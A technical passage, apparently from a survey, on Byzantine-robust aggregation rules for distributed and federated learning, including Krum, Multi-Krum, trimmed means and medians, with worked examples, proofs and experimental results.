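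They also explained why state machine replication, the standard remedy for Byzantine failures, would not suit distributed training. In replication, several machines carry out the same operations so that the system can outvote the faulty ones. If the machines agreed on which examples to use, each would have to process all of them, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work. If they agreed on an update instead, they could not check that whoever proposed it had computed it from real data. Krum avoids both problems by comparing the updates with one another and choosing one that lies close to many of the others.

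*Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, by Yudong Chen, Lili Su and Jiaming Xu, followed in May 2017 and drew explicitly on both fields. Its model includes Byzantine machines that act in every round, and its server combines the gradients with an estimator the paper describes as widely used in robust statistics. The server divides the n clients into k batches, averages the gradients within each batch, and takes the geometric median of the k averages. The f Byzantine clients can corrupt at most f batches, so most batches are good whenever k > 2f.

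For a model with one parameter, six clients might send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 10, of which only the last is false. Three batches of two have averages of 0.9, 1.15 and 5.75, and the median is 1.15, close to the honest mean of 1.12. Averaging within batches reduces the noise in the honest values before the median removes the outlier, but one bad client corrupts the average of its whole batch.

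Chen and colleagues also had to account for attackers influencing θ, and therefore the gradients that honest clients later compute from the same data. They proved that the combined gradient is close to the true one at all relevant values of θ simultaneously, so the result holds wherever the attackers steer the model. Neither field's standard model would have required this kind of proof, which applies a statistical argument to an attacker from distributed computing.

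Yudong Chen also co-wrote *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) with Dong Yin and others. They still assumed Byzantine clients but returned to trimming and medians for each coordinate, which take little computation even when d is large. They cited Huber and, like statisticians, asked how fast the error shrinks as the clients collect more data. The same year, in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li described the attackers by the fraction of machines they control, much as Huber had described contamination by ε, and derived how the number of training rounds needed depends on that fraction.

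### Borrowing and rediscovery in the citations

In the abstract of *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, a December 2017 conference paper, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that Krum is the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed stochastic gradient descent. The claim is narrow enough to be defensible, since Feng and colleagues had combined finished models, and Su and Vaidya had not covered the training of models with many continuous parameters. But it concerns the whole training procedure, and some of the ideas in that procedure were much older.

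The March preprint cites 25 works. Seven come from the theory of distributed computing, including those by Lamport, Lynch, Mendes and Herlihy, and Su and Vaidya. Most of the others concern machine learning and optimisation, and none of the 25 is about robust statistics or anomaly detectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues wrote a short version for a distributed-computing conference that July. *Brief Announcement* cites 12 works, none of them on robust statistics.

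Both texts still use statistical ideas. The preprint compares one step of its proof to "the median technique", relying on the fact that the median of more than 2f numbers always lies between two honest ones. The July version compares the same part of the proof to the geometric median. Neither cites a statistician for these comparisons. Both also discuss a rule that examines every subset of n − f updates and picks the one with the smallest diameter (the distance between its two most distant members). They reject it only because it takes too long to compute.

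The rule reappeared the following year in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, where El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) named it Brute and used it as a benchmark for small numbers of clients. This time they called it "reminiscent of" the minimum volume ellipsoid, an estimator introduced by the statistician Peter Rousseeuw in 1985. Rousseeuw's method finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains about half of the data and takes its centre as the estimate. Brute averages the most tightly clustered n − f updates. Both methods select a compact majority, ignore everything outside it, and are very slow to compute exactly. El Mhamdi and colleagues calculated that with 57 clients, 27 of them Byzantine, a computer checking a billion subsets per second would need more than five months for one aggregation.

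They also cited Rousseeuw for the fact that linear combinations such as the average are not robust, which the preprint had proved as its first lemma without mentioning earlier work. They cited him too for the limit of one half on the share of bad data that an estimator can tolerate.

This sequence suggests that the Krum group found the smallest-diameter rule independently and recognised the related statistical estimator later. It isn't proof, since authors leave out works they know, especially in a short paper. But when the group introduced the rule and dismissed it as too slow, it would have had good reason to mention a known estimator built on the same idea, and it did mention the estimator a year later. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe a similar rediscovery in their own field. In 1993, researchers devised dropout, a common method of training neural networks with some units switched off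 at random, to make networks tolerate faults. Others rediscovered it about 20 years later as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely.

NIPS (2017) accepted the Krum paper and published three reviews of it, none of which mentions robust statistics either. One reviewer believed this was the first paper to explore a view of fault tolerance "already established in other contexts", and asked how an operator should know f. A similar question had troubled Cretu and colleagues when they had to guess the share of bad training data. Another reviewer, who identified as a machine learner and not an expert in distributed computing, complained that Krum did much worse than the average when there were no Byzantine clients, and voted against the paper. Statisticians call this requirement efficiency, though the reviewer did not use the term.

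*Fall of Empires* (2019), by other researchers, makes the distinction explicit. It describes the median as a well-studied robust estimator that applies naturally to Byzantine clients, but Krum as "not based on robust statistics". That is a fair account of Krum's origins, though Krum does resemble older estimators. The Krum group also began to cite more widely. Its 2019 paper *AGGREGATHOR*, about a training system that uses such rules, cites Krum alongside work by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues on robust estimation in many dimensions.

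By 2026, researchers were including robust statistics in their histories of the field. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), co-written by El Mhamdi, begins its list of early work with the geometric median, which it credits to Rousseeuw's 1985 paper, and lists Krum after it. This history is loose, because the geometric median is decades older than 1985 and the preprint that introduced Krum does not cite Rousseeuw. Readers who relied on it would conclude that Krum's designers had started from robust statistics, which the citations from 2017 do not support.

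The preprint and the July version cite none of the studies of poisoned anomaly detectors. The main text of the 2018 paper cites *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, but its reference list names only Biggio and Laskov as authors and omits Blaine Nelson, the one who had worked on the PCA detector. The main text also cites Biggio and Roli's survey of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning. El Mhamdi's slides include a 2004 attack by Stern and colleagues as an earlier example of poisoning. The group therefore knew that poisoning had a history in computer security, but these citations don't show that it knew of ANTIDOTE or the sanitization methods.

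The patent application for Krum, *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2020), lists the detection of network intruders among the uses it claims. The Berkeley group had poisoned and defended a detector of network attacks in 2008 and 2009. This overlap is no evidence that the inventors had read the earlier work, because the patent application also names spam filters, recommender systems and character recognition, in what looks like a stock list of uses for machine learning.

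## Coordinate-wise medians and trimmed means as aggregation rules

A server can apply the statisticians' estimators to client updates by treating each of the d parameters as a separate list of n numbers. This avoids the safe areas that distributed computing had needed for vectors, and sorting d short lists takes little longer than averaging them. Two research teams analysed rules of this kind in 2018. One worked mainly at Berkeley, where ANTIDOTE had originated nine years earlier, but its paper cites no work on anomaly detectors. It does cite the median-of-means method from the 1980s, which takes the median of several groups' averages. Chen, Su and Xu had done much the same with batches of clients, whereas here each client is its own group.

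### The two rules

For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median outputs the median of the n values the clients sent. If n is even, it averages the middle two.

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the n values for a parameter, drops the b smallest and the b largest, and averages the rest. With the sorted values written as v(1) ≤ … ≤ v(n), the output is

[v(b+1) + … + v(n−b)] / (n − 2b)

The server may drop different clients for different parameters, so the output is usually a vector that no client sent.

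For the seven updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10, the mean of the five honest updates is 1.12. The median of all seven is 1.2, and the trimmed mean that drops two values from each end (b = 2) is 1.27. Dropping only one value from each end leaves a 10 in the average and raises it to 2.96. Dropping three leaves only 1.2, so the median is the trimmed mean with the maximum trimming.

If there are more than 2f clients, the median always equals an honest value or lies between two of them. At most half of a list can lie below its median, and the n − f honest values make up more than half, so they cannot all lie below the median. For the same reason, they cannot all lie above it.

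Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, used this fact to prove that training with the median converges under certain conditions. The fact alone gives a weak guarantee, because the honest value furthest from the truth may be far off. Their bound on the median's expected squared error is n − f times the variance of a single honest value, so it grows as more honest clients join, even though more honest data should reduce the error.

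### Error rates for the median and the trimmed mean

The Berkeley group, led by Dong Yin, obtained much sharper bounds in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. In its setting, each client's N examples come independently from the same distribution, and the client keeps them throughout training. Honest clients report the gradient over all their examples. The main theorems assume a strongly convex loss, which curves upward at no less than some minimum rate in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Each round brings the model closer to that point by a fixed factor, until it reaches a remaining error that more rounds cannot remove. Writing α for the malicious share f/n, the remaining error is of order

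trimmed mean: α/√N + 1/√(Nn)

median: α/√N + 1/√(Nn) + 1/N

These expressions leave out constants, logarithms and the effect of d. (In the trimmed mean's bound, both terms grow in proportion to d, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2019) write out in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.)

The first term, α/√N, is the bias that malicious clients can cause. An average over N examples has a standard deviation of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation for one example, so honest values cluster within about that distance of the true gradient. Malicious clients can shift the median only within this cluster. In Huber's model, 10% contamination moved the median by 0.14 standard deviations, which here is 0.14σ/√N. Adding clients doesn't reduce the bias if the malicious share stays the same, but giving each client four times as many examples halves it.

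The second term, 1/√(Nn), is the sampling error of an average over all Nn examples, and it would remain even if every client were honest.

The third term, 1/N, arises because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. Suppose the gradients for single examples follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most are small and a few are large. If each client has one example, the median of the clients' values approaches 0.69, not 1, as the number of clients grows. If each client averages N examples, the distribution of their values is more symmetric, and the median approaches about 1 − 1/(3N). With 100 examples per client, the median is only about 0.003 below the mean.

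For 100 clients, ten of them malicious, the table gives the size of each term when σ is 1 and the constants are ignored.

| Examples per client | α/√N | 1/√(Nn) | 1/N (median only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The extra term stops mattering once each client has about as many examples as there are clients. Hospitals may well meet this condition. In a round with 6,500 phones, like those that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model, each phone would need several thousand examples.

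These rates improved on that of Chen, Su and Xu's earlier batch method, which had a bias of order √α/√N. With 1% of clients malicious, √α is 0.1, ten times as large as α. For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, Yin's group proved only that training reaches a point where the gradient is about as small as these rates. Such a point need not be a good model, and the 2019 paper shows that attackers can exploit this by trapping training far from any real minimum.

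### What each rule assumes about honest gradients

The trimmed mean's guarantee requires light tails: the probability of an extreme gradient value must fall at least exponentially with its size. The proof shows where this enters. Let t be the distance between the honest mean and the true gradient for one parameter, and let s be the largest such distance for any single honest client. Trimming removes at most 2b honest values, and at most f malicious values survive. The survivors lie between honest values, so they too are within s of the truth. If b is at least f, the error is therefore at most

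(t + 3(b/n)s) / (1 − 2b/n)

This bound depends on the worst honest client. Light tails keep s within a logarithmic factor of a typical client's error.

The median's guarantee rests on weaker assumptions, requiring only that the gradients have bounded variance and bounded absolute skewness, which is the average cubed distance from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. However, α must stay below one half by a margin that depends on the skewness and the number of clients. The constants can also be loose. For its linear regression example, the paper proves that the absolute skewness is at most 480. With that bound, the theorem would require more than 200,000 examples per client, though the true skewness is presumably far smaller.

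The need for light tails comes from this particular proof. *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019) showed that a variant of the trimmed mean is as accurate as any method can be, up to constants, for estimating the mean of any one-dimensional distribution with finite variance, even when an adversary corrupts some of the data. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proved a similar result for the trimmed mean under still weaker assumptions. Both results cover a single estimate, though, not training in which attackers can steer the model.

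### Choosing how much to trim

Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires an estimate of f. If b is smaller than f, the attackers can all send values at the same extreme, and at least one will survive trimming. With b = 1, replacing each of the two tens in the example with 1,000 raises the output from 2.96 to about 201. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) uses the trimmed mean to show that a rule designed for b malicious clients may fail completely when there are more than b.

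Setting b too high has a cost as well. Chen and colleagues measure it by the robustness coefficient, which is the worst-case squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean, divided by the variance of the honest updates. For any rule that tolerates b malicious clients when f are actually present, the coefficient is at least

b / (n − f − b)

With 100 clients and five attackers, this lower bound is 0.06 for b = 5, 0.27 for b = 20 and 0.9 for b = 45.

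Using the median amounts to always assuming the largest possible b. Suppose 100 honest clients disagree about one parameter, with 51 sending 0 and 49 sending 1. The mean is 0.49, but the median is 0, almost one standard deviation away. A trimmed mean with b = 5 gives 0.489. An operator who has good reason to think that attackers are rare can therefore get a more accurate result from light trimming, but risks losing all protection if that judgement is wrong.

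### Why no rule can do much better

Yin's group also proved a lower bound, using the task of estimating the mean of a normal distribution. Each client is malicious with probability α. Let P₁ be the distribution of an honest client's N examples if the true mean is μ₁, and P₂ their distribution if it is μ₂. When the two means are close, P₁ and P₂ largely overlap, and malicious clients can make up the difference. If the true mean is μ₁, they send data that would be more likely under μ₂, and vice versa. They can choose the distributions of their false data, Q₁ and Q₂, so that

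(1 − α)P₁ + αQ₁ = (1 − α)P₂ + αQ₂

This is Huber's contaminated sample with clients in place of observations. The server receives the same mixture in both cases, so it cannot tell which mean is correct, even with unlimited clients and full access to their data.

Attackers can hide a gap of at least 2ασ/√N between the two means in this way, so any estimate must miss one of them by at least ασ/√N. For α = 0.1, the exact calculation gives a gap of 0.28σ/√N and an unavoidable error of 0.14σ/√N. A one-sided attack moves the median of normal data by exactly this error.

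Even without attackers, no method can estimate a mean from Nn examples with an error smaller than order 1/√(Nn). Together the two limits match the trimmed mean's rate in α, N and n, up to logarithmic factors. Those factors can reflect a real loss of accuracy. According to *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025), the trimmed mean is optimal for the wider class of sub-Gaussian distributions, where the smallest possible bias is of order α√log(1/α), but not for normal distributions, where the smallest possible bias is of order α.

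### The experiments on handwritten digits

Yin's group tested the rules on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided the 60,000 training images at random among the clients. The malicious clients replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients normally. The first test used logistic regression, which has a convex loss, and the second used a convolutional neural network.

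| Model | Malicious clients | Mean, no attack | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2 of 40 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 1 of 10 | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

With logistic regression, both rules recovered almost all of the lost accuracy. With the neural network, accuracy still fell by 3.6 percentage points under the trimmed mean and 6.9 under the median when one client in ten mislabelled its data. In a third test, each of ten clients trained a complete logistic model and sent it once, and one client had random labels. The coordinate-wise median of the ten models was 89.0% accurate, compared with 83.7% for their average and 91.8% for the average without an attack.

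The conditions favoured the defence. The honest clients had similar data, and in the first two tests the server trimmed exactly the right number of clients. The attack was also mild. The malicious clients sent false gradients with moderate values, which were hard to spot but not chosen to do as much damage as possible.

*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several aggregation rules on MNIST with 20 clients whose data differed considerably. With seven malicious clients, training with the trimmed mean gave 92.4% accuracy when they falsified labels, 60.6% when they sent a large multiple of the honest average, and 31.7% under a bit-flipping attack. The last two figures varied widely between runs. With five malicious clients, accuracy under those two attacks was about 88% and 92%, respectively.

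### Averaging the values nearest the median

The trimmed mean discards honest values even when all the malicious values are at one end. In the seven-number example, it drops 0.8 and 1.0 along with the tens. Xie and colleagues proposed a variant, mean around median, which averages the n − f values nearest the median. In the example, the five values nearest the median of 1.2 are the honest ones, so the output is their mean, 1.12. This rule also needs an estimate of f, and it keeps any malicious value that lies close enough to the median.

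In one test on MNIST with 20 clients, six malicious clients sent the negative sum of the honest gradients multiplied by 10²⁰. Mean around median trained the model as well as averaging did without an attack, but the coordinate-wise median reached a bad solution. The likely reason is that six extreme values at one end move the median to about the 30th percentile of the honest values, roughly half a standard deviation from their centre. Because the attackers pushed against the honest gradient in every coordinate, the median could point the wrong way even though it stayed within the honest range. Mean around median discarded the six malicious values, but values this extreme are the easiest for it to handle.

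Xie and colleagues also considered faults that affect different clients in different coordinates, as when errors corrupt individual numbers in transit. Every client's vector might then contain a wrong number, even if only a few values in each coordinate are wrong. Krum outputs one of these vectors, so it can fail. The coordinate-wise median and mean around median still work if most of the values in every coordinate are correct. When they altered one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates, these were the only rules tested that still worked.

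### Clustering each coordinate

Two years earlier, Shen, Tople and Saxena had proposed *AUROR* (2016), which examines coordinates separately but then removes whole clients. They designed it for a system in which clients upload gradients with random noise added to protect privacy, and considered attackers who could falsify only their own data.

For each coordinate, Auror divides the clients' values into two clusters. If the distance between the clusters' centres exceeds a set threshold, it treats the coordinate as informative and the smaller cluster as suspicious. In the seven-number example, the centres are 1.12 and 10, and the two tens form the smaller cluster. The server removes any client that falls in the smaller cluster for more than half of the informative coordinates, then trains on the remaining clients' updates. An honest client with a few odd values is therefore not removed. In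 one test, two honest clients each fell in the smaller cluster for three of the 64 informative coordinates.

Shen and colleagues gave 30 clients 2,000 digit images each. The malicious clients filled their data with copies of one digit, labelled as another. When 30% of the clients were malicious, they reduced the model's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points. The defence, Auror, identified all of them and limited the loss to 3 points. It also caught every malicious client in the main tests on images of traffic signs.

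Attackers could evade Auror by poisoning less of their data. When 20% of clients were malicious, Auror detected all of them if each poisoned 20% of its data, but none if each poisoned only 14%. In the second case, the model misclassified 34% of fives as threes. That is a considerable success for an attacker who wants that particular error, although Shen and colleagues regard the attack as a failure because overall accuracy fell by only 3 points. Anomaly detectors with a fixed limit had already shown the same weakness.

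Shen and colleagues did know some of the earlier work, since they cite ANTIDOTE and a 2011 study of poisoned spam filters and intrusion detectors. They list ANTIDOTE among defences for recommendation systems, so they may not have known it well. They considered earlier defences unsuitable because those needed the raw training data or a trusted model, and their server had neither.

### A robust loss from 2026

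The rule that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2026 combines several of these older ideas. Its output is the vector v that minimises the sum of a truncated quadratic loss over the clients. A client's loss is half the squared distance between its update and v when that distance is at most a threshold τ, and constant beyond τ. Updates farther than τ from v therefore do not affect the result. The server starts from an initial v, moves it toward the mean of the updates within τ of it, and repeats.

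To set τ, the server estimates the centre of the honest updates with the coordinate-wise median and their spread with the median absolute deviation, which ANTIDOTE also used. In the seven-number example, with f = 2 and v starting at the median of 1.2, the threshold is about 0.47, which includes all five honest values and excludes the two values of 10. The first step moves v to 1.14, and further steps bring it to the honest mean of 1.12.

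With seven malicious clients out of 20, the new rule's accuracy stayed above 91% under all six attacks that Wang and colleagues tried, while the coordinate-wise median's fell to 58% under its worst attack. The formula for τ still requires an estimate of f. Wang and colleagues suggest using the largest number of malicious clients the rule can tolerate, which keeps the rule robust but increases its error.

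## Choosing the updates that lie closest together: Krum and related rules

Coordinate-wise rules ignore which values came from the same client. Another family of rules compares whole updates and searches for a majority that lies close together, assuming that honest clients send similar vectors. Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid applied this idea to contaminated data in 1985. Krum, the best-known rule of this kind in federated learning, searches for a compact majority around each update in turn, which takes far less computation than finding the ellipsoid.

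### The subset with the smallest diameter

The nearest federated equivalent of Rousseeuw's method is Brute, which averages the set of n − f updates with the smallest diameter (the distance between the two updates furthest apart).

With the seven updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10, and f = 2, there are 21 subsets of five. The five honest updates have a diameter of 0.7, while any subset that includes a 10 has a diameter of at least 8.9. The server therefore averages the honest updates and gets 1.12.

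The rule works because the n − f honest updates form one of the candidate subsets, so the winning subset must be at least as compact. If n > 2f, the winning subset contains at least one honest update. Any malicious update in it is therefore no further from that honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.

The number of subsets is n!/(f!(n − f)!), which grows very quickly. With n = 57 clients, f = 27 of them malicious, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets, which is why El Mhamdi and colleagues calculated that a single aggregation would take five months.

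### Why two colluders can defeat the most central update

A rule that needs less computation picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues considered this rule in the Krum preprint and found that it tolerates one malicious client but not two.

The sum of squared distances is smallest at the mean, so the rule always picks the update nearest the mean of all n. One attacker can send a remote vector that drags the mean away, and the other can send a vector placed exactly where the mean ends up, which is the masking that statisticians had described. If the attackers in the example send 100 and 17.6 instead of two tens, the seven updates add up to 123.2 and their mean is 17.6, so the server picks 17.6. If the first attacker sent 1,000, the second could send 167.6 and be picked, so the attackers can move the result as far as they like.

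A lone attacker can move the mean only with its own update, which shifts it by 1/n of the distance between that update and the mean of the others. If the attacker sends an update far from the honest ones, an honest update will therefore be nearer the mean.

The attack works in this example only because the rule squares the distances. Choosing the update with the smallest sum of unsquared distances gives the medoid, which here is 1.2 despite the 100 and the 17.6. Krum still squares the distances but leaves the most distant updates out of each sum.

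### How Krum scores an update

For each update uᵢ, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates nearest to it. The score of uᵢ is the sum of the squared distances to these neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 nearest neighbours j

Krum outputs the update with the lowest score. If several updates tie, it picks the one from the client with the smallest identification number. The rule requires n > 2f + 2, so it needs at least seven clients to tolerate two malicious ones. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire around the early ninth century.

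In the example, each update has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Update | Nearest three | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 1.2 | 1.1, 1.0, 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 (each) | 10, 1.5, 1.2 | 149.69 |

Krum selects 1.0, which is 0.12 below the honest mean of 1.12. Each of the two tens is close to the other, but the score uses three neighbours, so the remaining two are honest updates more than eight units away.

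Most of the computation goes into finding the distance between every pair of updates. In the short version of July 2017, Blanchard and colleagues give it as order n²d. For 57 clients there are 1,596 pairs, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁶ subsets. Averaging still takes much less computation, at order nd. With the 6,500 phones that trained Google's Japanese keyboard model, Krum would compute about 21 million distances between long vectors in every round.

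### Why a malicious winner must lie near honest updates

If Krum selects an honest update, the server takes a noisy but genuine step. The proof is harder when Krum selects a malicious update, which may be any vector and may depend on what the honest clients sent.

Suppose Krum selects a malicious update b. Its score is then no higher than the score of any honest update uᵢ. Some neighbours of uᵢ may also be malicious, but the distances between honest updates limit how much they can add to its score, and so how high b's score can be. The update uᵢ has n − f − 2 neighbours among the n − 1 other updates, which leaves f + 1 that are not neighbours. At most f of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and every malicious neighbour of uᵢ is at least as close to uᵢ as that honest update is.

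The distances between honest updates therefore limit the whole score of uᵢ, and with it the score of b. At least n − 2f − 2 of b's neighbours are honest. Since n > 2f + 2, this is at least one, so b cannot be far from the honest updates. An honest client has n − f − 1 honest peers, and Krum counts only n − f − 2 neighbours so that at least one honest peer is always left out.

Attackers can still get Krum to choose their update by staying close to the honest ones. If both send 1.49 in the example, each has a score of 0.084, which is lower than the score of the update 1.0. Krum's output then moves from near the middle of the honest updates almost to their upper end.

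Blanchard and colleagues left open whether n had to exceed 2f + 2. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) showed that Krum can tolerate any minority of malicious clients if it scores each update against its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours instead of n − f − 2. In the example, Krum then uses four neighbours and selects 1.1, which has a score of 0.27.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses the same version and a simpler argument. An honest update's total distance to its n − f − 1 nearest neighbours is at most its total distance to the other n − f − 1 honest updates, because those neighbours are the closest updates. This holds however the honest updates are distributed.

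### The gradient must exceed the noise

A bound on the distance between Krum's output and the honest updates does not by itself ensure that training makes progress. If the true gradient g is short, even a small error can reverse its direction. Let σ be the standard deviation of one entry of an honest update, so that √d·σ is the typical length of the noise in the whole vector. Blanchard and colleagues proved that Krum's average output lies within η√d·σ of g, where

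η² = 2 × (n − f + [f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)] / (n − 2f − 2))

If g is longer than η√d·σ, every vector within that distance of g makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with it. Small enough steps in the direction opposite to Krum's output then reduce the loss on average.

This condition is hard to meet. With 100 clients, η is about 21 when ten are malicious, 69 when 33 are, and 346 when 48 are. In the seven-number example, η is 7.3 and the standard deviation of the honest values is 0.26, so the gradient would have to exceed 1.9. The gradient is only about 1.1, so the theorem doesn't cover this example, although Krum does well on it.

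Part of this comes from a loose bound in the proof. The formula gives η = √(2n), or about 14 for 100 clients, even with no malicious clients, because one step adds up the possible errors of every client whose update might be selected. Blanchard and colleagues listed reducing η as an open problem. Honest clients can also reduce the noise by using more examples per update.

Toward the end of training, the condition fails however tight the formula is, because the gradient shrinks to zero as the model approaches a minimum, while the noise from drawing random examples usually does not. In their convergence theorem, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the gradient goes to zero, assuming that the noise stays small relative to the gradient everywhere. They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic near a minimum, and interpret the theorem as showing that the model reaches a basin where the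 loss is "almost flat". Inside that basin, attackers can hide harmful updates in the noise to steer the server.

El Mhamdi says in his slides that stopping training early is enough to deal with small gradients near convergence. That is reasonable if the model is already good when it enters the basin, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because a flat region need not be near a good minimum and a large η makes the basin wide.

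### The first experiments and the reviewers' objection

The March 2017 preprint contained no experiments. For the December conference version, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on the MNIST digits and on spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails. According to the paper's three reviews, Krum did much better than averaging when a third of the clients were malicious, but much worse when none were.

The lag is expected because Krum uses one client's gradient and discards the rest, whereas averaging the gradients of 20 honest clients reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5. Losing this noise reduction mattered especially in the main test, where the honest clients computed each gradient from just three examples. One reviewer asked why the batches were so small.

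Another of the paper's tests measured the accuracy lost in exchange for resilience by comparing errors after 500 rounds for different batch sizes. The same reviewer pointed out that this was early in training. Even with a batch of 100, near the top of the range, 500 rounds use 50,000 examples, less than one pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images. The comparison therefore didn't show whether Krum would eventually catch up or settle on a worse model. A second reviewer asked whether the loss in accuracy was bounded.

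The reviewer who voted against the paper went further, arguing that averaging would remain competitive at realistic failure rates and that Krum was worthwhile only if at least a third of the machines were sure to be Byzantine. This argument is convincing for machines that occasionally make moderate errors, but it fails for an attacker because a single client can set the average to any value, as the preprint's first lemma shows. The reviewer's complaint about accuracy without an attack was sound, and the rebuttal did not change the reviewer's vote.

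Later tests by other researchers confirmed the gap. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) trained neural networks on several data sets with no attackers and reported these error rates:

| Data | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 11% | 6% | 6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 29% | 17% | 17% |
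| Breast cancer diagnosis | 3% | 2% | 3% |

On MNIST, Krum's error stayed at about 10% when malicious clients sent random noise or mislabelled their data. Krum resisted these crude attacks well, but the trimmed mean's error was only 7%. Krum's robustness had a drawback in every round and gave it no advantage over the trimmed mean against these attacks.

The patent application by Blanchard and colleagues includes one possible remedy. In each round, the server averages the updates with probability p and otherwise uses Krum, and p decreases during training. This would speed up the early rounds, when gradients are large. But a malicious client could control the model completely in any round that used the average, so the remedy suits accidental faults better than attacks.

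### Multi-Krum

The more important remedy was to average several updates that each lie close to their nearest neighbors. Blanchard and colleagues had already suggested this in the preprint under the name m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m winners to average. They sketched a proof for this version, which takes m times as much computation as Krum. They also mentioned computing the scores once and averaging the m updates with the lowest scores, but left the proof for that version open.

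Researchers now use the name Multi-Krum for the version that needs less computation. With m = 1 it is Krum. With m = 3 in the seven-number example, it averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and outputs 1.1. With m = n − f = 5, it averages all five honest updates and outputs 1.12. With m = 6 it must include a 10, and the output rises to 2.6.

The conference paper tested Multi-Krum with m = n − f. One reviewer objected that this choice presumes the operator knows f, and asked for results with other values of m. Krum also needs f to set the number of neighbours. If the server in the example assumed f = 0, each update would have five neighbours, every honest update would have a 10 among them, and the winner would be 1.5, the honest update nearest the attackers. Overestimating f is safer. In their 2025 study of wrong guesses, Chen and colleagues showed that when the guess is at least f, the winner's score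 has a bound that depends only on the spread of the honest updates.

The difficulty remains in practice. The Multi-Krum implementation in Flower, a widely used federated learning library, still requires the operator to supply both the number of malicious clients and the number of updates to select (*Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*).

Multi-Krum largely resolves the reviewers' complaint about speed. When Xie and colleagues trained a network on MNIST without attackers, Multi-Krum did as well as averaging, while Krum and the medoid were the slowest of the rules they tested. *AGGREGATHOR* measured the overhead in a working system built on Google's TensorFlow. Without attacks, Multi-Krum added 19% compared with ordinary TensorFlow. Bulyan, a stricter rule that filters the selected updates again coordinate by coordinate, added 43%.

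The theory is consistent with these results. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, proved that a combination of the two rules can learn at (n − f)/n times the speed of averaging. With n = 100 clients, of which f = 10 are malicious, that is 90%. By the same reasoning, a rule that uses a single update would learn at 1%.

Papers disagree about when Multi-Krum was first given a theoretical guarantee. *AGGREGATHOR* reported a proof in 2019, for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any m up to n − f − 2, that the output points in roughly the right direction on average, which Blanchard and colleagues had already proved for Krum. In 2022, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounded the distance between the output and the honest mean for its own version of Multi-Krum, which has the extra neighbour, and for any m up to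 n − f. Yet *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) describes its own proof as the first theoretical guarantee for Multi-Krum, although El Mhamdi co-wrote both that paper and *AGGREGATHOR*. Its narrower advance is to give upper and lower bounds on Multi-Krum's robustness coefficient. The 2026 paper also lists about a dozen studies that favoured Multi-Krum over Krum, some of which didn't test Krum.

### The geometric median of group means

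Multi-Krum averages after it has removed suspicious updates. Chen, Su and Xu reversed the order in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, where the server first averages within groups of clients and then takes the geometric median of the group means. The geometric median of k vectors y₁, …, yₖ is the vector v that minimises the sum of plain distances

‖v − y₁‖ + … + ‖v − yₖ‖

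With one parameter this is the ordinary median, and squaring the distances would turn it into the mean. Without the squares, each vector pulls v toward itself with the same force however far away it is, so an attacker gains little by sending a larger vector.

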